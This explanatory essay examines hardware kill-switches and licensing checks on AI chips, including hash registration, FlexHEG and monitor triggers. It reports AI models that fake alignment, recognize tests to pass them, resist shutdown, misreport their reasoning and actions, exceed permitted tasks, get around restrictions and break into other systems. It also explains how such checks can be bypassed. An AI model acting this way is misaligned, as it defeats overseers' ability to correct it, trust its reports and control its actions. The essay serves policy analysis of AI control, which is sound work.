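Nvidia has already sold chips that slow down for a particular kind of work. In February 2021, gamers were struggling to buy graphics cards because people were using them to mine cryptocurrency. Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that the driver software for the company's new GeForce RTX 3060 would detect the mining of Ethereum, a popular cryptocurrency, and cut the mining rate by about half. ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining* noted at the time that the limit didn't cover all cryptocurrencies.

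Nvidia said a secure link between the driver, the chip and the firmware would prevent anyone from removing the RTX 3060's hash rate limit. Miners got around the limit, and the card ran at full speed again, according to *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*.

Ethereum mining should have been about as easy to recognize as any workload could be, because every miner ran the same published algorithm repeatedly and Nvidia knew in advance what to look for. A hostile AI has no such standard pattern. However, Nvidia was protecting a consumer graphics card, and a mistake lost it some goodwill among gamers. A government that required a limit on AI chips could demand much stronger protection, though the people trying to defeat it would also have more to gain.

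### Chips that run only registered models

A chip could check which model it is about to run using a *hash function*, which turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length. The same file always gives the same number, called its *hash*, and changing even one digit of the file gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice make a second file with the same hash.

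Built from the same tools as a license, a check on registered models could work like this:

1. A developer submits a file of weights, *w*, to the authority.
2. If the authority approves the model, it computes the hash, *h* = H(*w*), and signs it.
3. When somebody loads a model, the chip computes the hash of the file it has received.
4. The chip looks for a valid signature on that hash, and runs the model only if it finds one.

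The check would be quick. Hashing a terabyte of weights at 10 gigabytes a second takes 100 seconds, and the chip only has to do it when it loads the model.

Registration would let the authority withdraw approval from one model instead of one owner. Suppose the 20 hostile clusters in the invented example all run the same model, and 400 of the harmless clusters run it too. If the authority stopped approving that model's hash, 420 clusters would stop and the other 9,580 would continue, which is far better than a general halt. The authority also wouldn't need to find the copies, provided they were all on chips that made the check and received the updated list.

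The authority would need a list of approved models rather than banned ones. If chips refused only banned models, a hostile model could change one of its weights, get a new hash and keep running. A list of approved models prevents this, but it also stops a hospital from running an approved model it has adjusted to read its own scans, or a company from running one it has compressed to save memory.

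Training is an even bigger problem because it changes the weights at every step. A run with a million steps produces a million versions of the model, and nobody could register them all in advance. Chips used for training would therefore need an exemption. But training and inference use the same chips, so the authority would need to check whether an exempt chip was really training, perhaps with a classifier like those above.

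The check must also be hard for the owner to bypass. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor that the owner's other software can't read or alter, to confirm that the model in use is the one evaluators examined. It warns that existing chips may not be secure enough to keep out a well-funded government. Ansari adds that these environments on AI chips do not yet support work spread over many chips, which frontier training requires. He considers them better suited for now to checks on a single chip.

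Even a perfect check would only confirm that the file matches one the authority approved. A stolen copy would pass because it has the same hash as the original. The same weights can also behave very differently under different instructions, as OpenAI found after the July attack. The authority could require developers to register a model's instructions too, but it couldn't register everything that users might type. And if the authority approved a hostile model by mistake, the model would pass the check on every chip and run.

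### Safety tests inside a training run

A chip could go further and enforce rules about how developers make a model. This is the idea behind *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or FlexHEG, which Petrie and colleagues used for the off-switch they defended. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo calling for prototypes, describes a second processor that sits beside the AI chip and decides whether the chip's work complies with a set of rules. It has four main parts:

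- A secure processor analyzes the program that the AI chip is about to run. Its rules are in software, so the parties to an agreement could change them without replacing the hardware.
- A set of inputs gives this processor the information it needs. They include a protected clock, counts of the AI chip's activity and messages from the secure processors on other chips. The AI chip's instructions might also have to pass through the secure processor before they could run.
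- A tamper-detecting enclosure can disable the chip permanently, perhaps with nanothermite, a material that burns at very high temperatures.
- A separate power source keeps the protection working while the chip is in transit or switched off.

The memo lists several rules that such a system could enforce, such as limits on the computing or data in a training run. The rule that comes closest to checking for hostility would require developers to build a standard set of safety evaluations into any sufficiently large run. The memo doesn't detail how this would work, but the secure processor could block any training program that lacked the evaluations. During training, it could pause the run at set intervals, run the evaluations on the current version of the model, and allow the next stage only if the score was good enough.

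This would prevent a developer from skipping the test, swapping in a safer model or misreporting the score, which a company can do when it runs its own test. This could also let outsiders test a model without seeing its weights, which O'Gara and colleagues consider a possible use of hardware mechanisms. A developer worried about trade secrets might accept that more readily than handing over the model.

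But a developer could keep retraining a model until it passed. Suppose each new version is still hostile and has an independent 30% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one of five versions passes is

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%.

The developer might do this in good faith, believing that each round of training had fixed the problem. The secure processor could record every failure and report it to the authority, which could ask for better evidence after the second or third attempt. Deciding what evidence would be enough requires judgment that the hardware can't supply.

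FlexHEG is also a long way from use. In August 2024, the memo rated the parts of the design at various early stages of readiness and described hopes of demonstrating prototypes by the end of 2025. In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. But in April 2026, Ansari still listed FlexHEG among the designs without a working prototype. He notes that nobody has published how much the AI chip would slow down if all its communication had to go through another processor. Because one processor would enforce all the rules, it would also be a single point of failure.

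### A monitor that triggers the chip

Tests during training can't show what a model will do a month after its release. A monitor could watch the model while it runs and send the chip a signal to stop. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton senior thesis, describes a circuit that would disable or slow a chip when it received a signal from a trusted outside monitor.

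Ma and Forzani explain that licensing is meant to stop unauthorized people, so it fails when an AI pursues something its authorized user doesn't want. Their design might work in that case because it could act on a warning from any source. The warning could come from a classifier on the chip itself, which would depend on progress in *interpretability*, the study of what goes on inside a model. They leave the detection of misaligned behavior to other researchers and concentrate on what the hardware should do afterward.

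Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in the September 20 incident, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert 15 minutes after the agent got around its restrictions, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. If the alert had automatically triggered the switch, the chips could have stopped within seconds. An automatic trigger would also have prevented OpenAI's staff from deciding in June that a warning wasn't serious.

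The drawback is that every false alarm also takes effect at once. Suppose monitors check each of 10,000 clusters every 15 minutes, or 960,000 checks a day. If one check in 1,000 gives a false alarm, the monitors will stop harmless clusters 960 times a day. To reduce this to about one a day, they would need a false-alarm rate of one in a million. It might be better for the monitors to slow the chips while a person reviews the evidence, though a slowed model can still act, and a reviewer must always be on duty.

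The evidence a monitor uses can also be misleading. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on models' written reasoning, and Ma and Forzani cite research in which models misrepresented their reasoning. A monitor that checked only actions, such as the connections an agent makes, would avoid that problem, but it would probably raise the alarm later, after the agent had already acted.

### The accuracy of the test

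All the proposals that address hostility rely on a test, whether before registration, during training or while the model is running. The test limits how many hostile systems the switch can catch.

Suppose the authority grants licenses only to models that pass a safety test. Let *s* be the share of hostile systems that run on chips with a working license check, and let *d* be the test's *detection rate*, the share of those systems that fail it. The switch can stop a hostile system on the strength of the test only if the system is on such a chip and fails, so the catch rate satisfies

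*c* ≤ *s* × *d*.

If 80% of hostile systems are on license-checking chips and the test detects 75% of them, the switch can catch at most 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%. It will catch fewer if some owners get around the check or the authority is slow to act. Better chips can raise *s*, but even unbreakable chips in every data center would leave the catch rate at 75% or less.

An imperfect test could be much better than a check on paperwork. In the example of 10,000 clusters, suppose that 80% of each kind of cluster have license-checking chips, that 1% of harmless models fail the test, and that the authority considers only the test result.

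| What the license depends on | Hostile stopped | Hostile missed | Harmless stopped | Hostile share of those stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork, as in the original example | 5 | 15 | 499 | 1% |
| A test that detects 75% | 12 | 8 | 80 | 13% |
| The same test, if hostile models recognize it four times out of five | 2.4 on average | 17.6 on average | 80 | 3% |

The original example assumed a license check on every chip, so the test does better in the second row even though fewer chips are under control. This result is the best argument for giving the switch evidence about the model.

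In the third row, a hostile model is assumed to always behave well when it recognizes a test, which cuts the detection rate from 75% to 15%. The switch then catches fewer hostile systems than checking the paperwork did. Repeating the test in different versions would help only if the model failed to recognize some of them.

These averages are also the same whether the clusters run different models or copies of one model, but the possible outcomes differ. If all 16 hostile clusters with license checks run the same model, the authority tests it once and applies the result to all of them. With a 75% detection rate, it then has a 75% chance of stopping all 16 and a 25% chance of stopping none.

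### What safety tests found in 2026

In practice, a model may recognize that it is being tested. Ma and Forzani cite work showing that frontier models have pretended to share their trainers' aims during supervised evaluations and have tried to avoid being shut down. A harmless model and a hostile one that hides its hostility well would get the same score, so the hostile models that pass will tend to be those best at hiding. This doesn't mean that a model that passes is probably hiding something.

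The tests do find problems. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of problems found in internal tests. Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, didn't always report accurately what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

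Jain's phrase suggests a matter of degree, but a license check must return a yes or a no. Mint reports that OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent at difficult tasks and making sure it did nothing unsafe or unauthorized. A company can weigh that tradeoff case by case, but an authority that issued licenses would have to set a passing score, and developers would soon learn to aim just above it.

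GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, shows how hard it would be to set that score. According to Mint, the UK AI Security Institute found that in simulations the model was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers. The Institute stressed that no real systems were involved. A strict authority might have refused the model a license based on those results, while a more lenient one might have approved it with extra monitoring, and the chips would have enforced either decision.

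Timing is also a problem because testing a model requires running it. The chips used for testing need a license before there is any result, and the chips used for training need one even earlier. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organizations' systems during tests, and the agent that reached a public chatbot in September was still in training. A license that depended on a finished safety test would have had to exempt all of that testing and training. Tests at intervals during training, as under FlexHEG, would reduce the problem, but the model would still have to run between tests.

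OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it disliked the results of its own tests, and no chip mechanism played a part. If the company had wanted to release the model anyway, a license would have made a difference only if the authority had known about the results or had run equally good tests of its own. The license would also have had to cover OpenAI's internal use of the model, because a company can keep the weights of a model it doesn't release.
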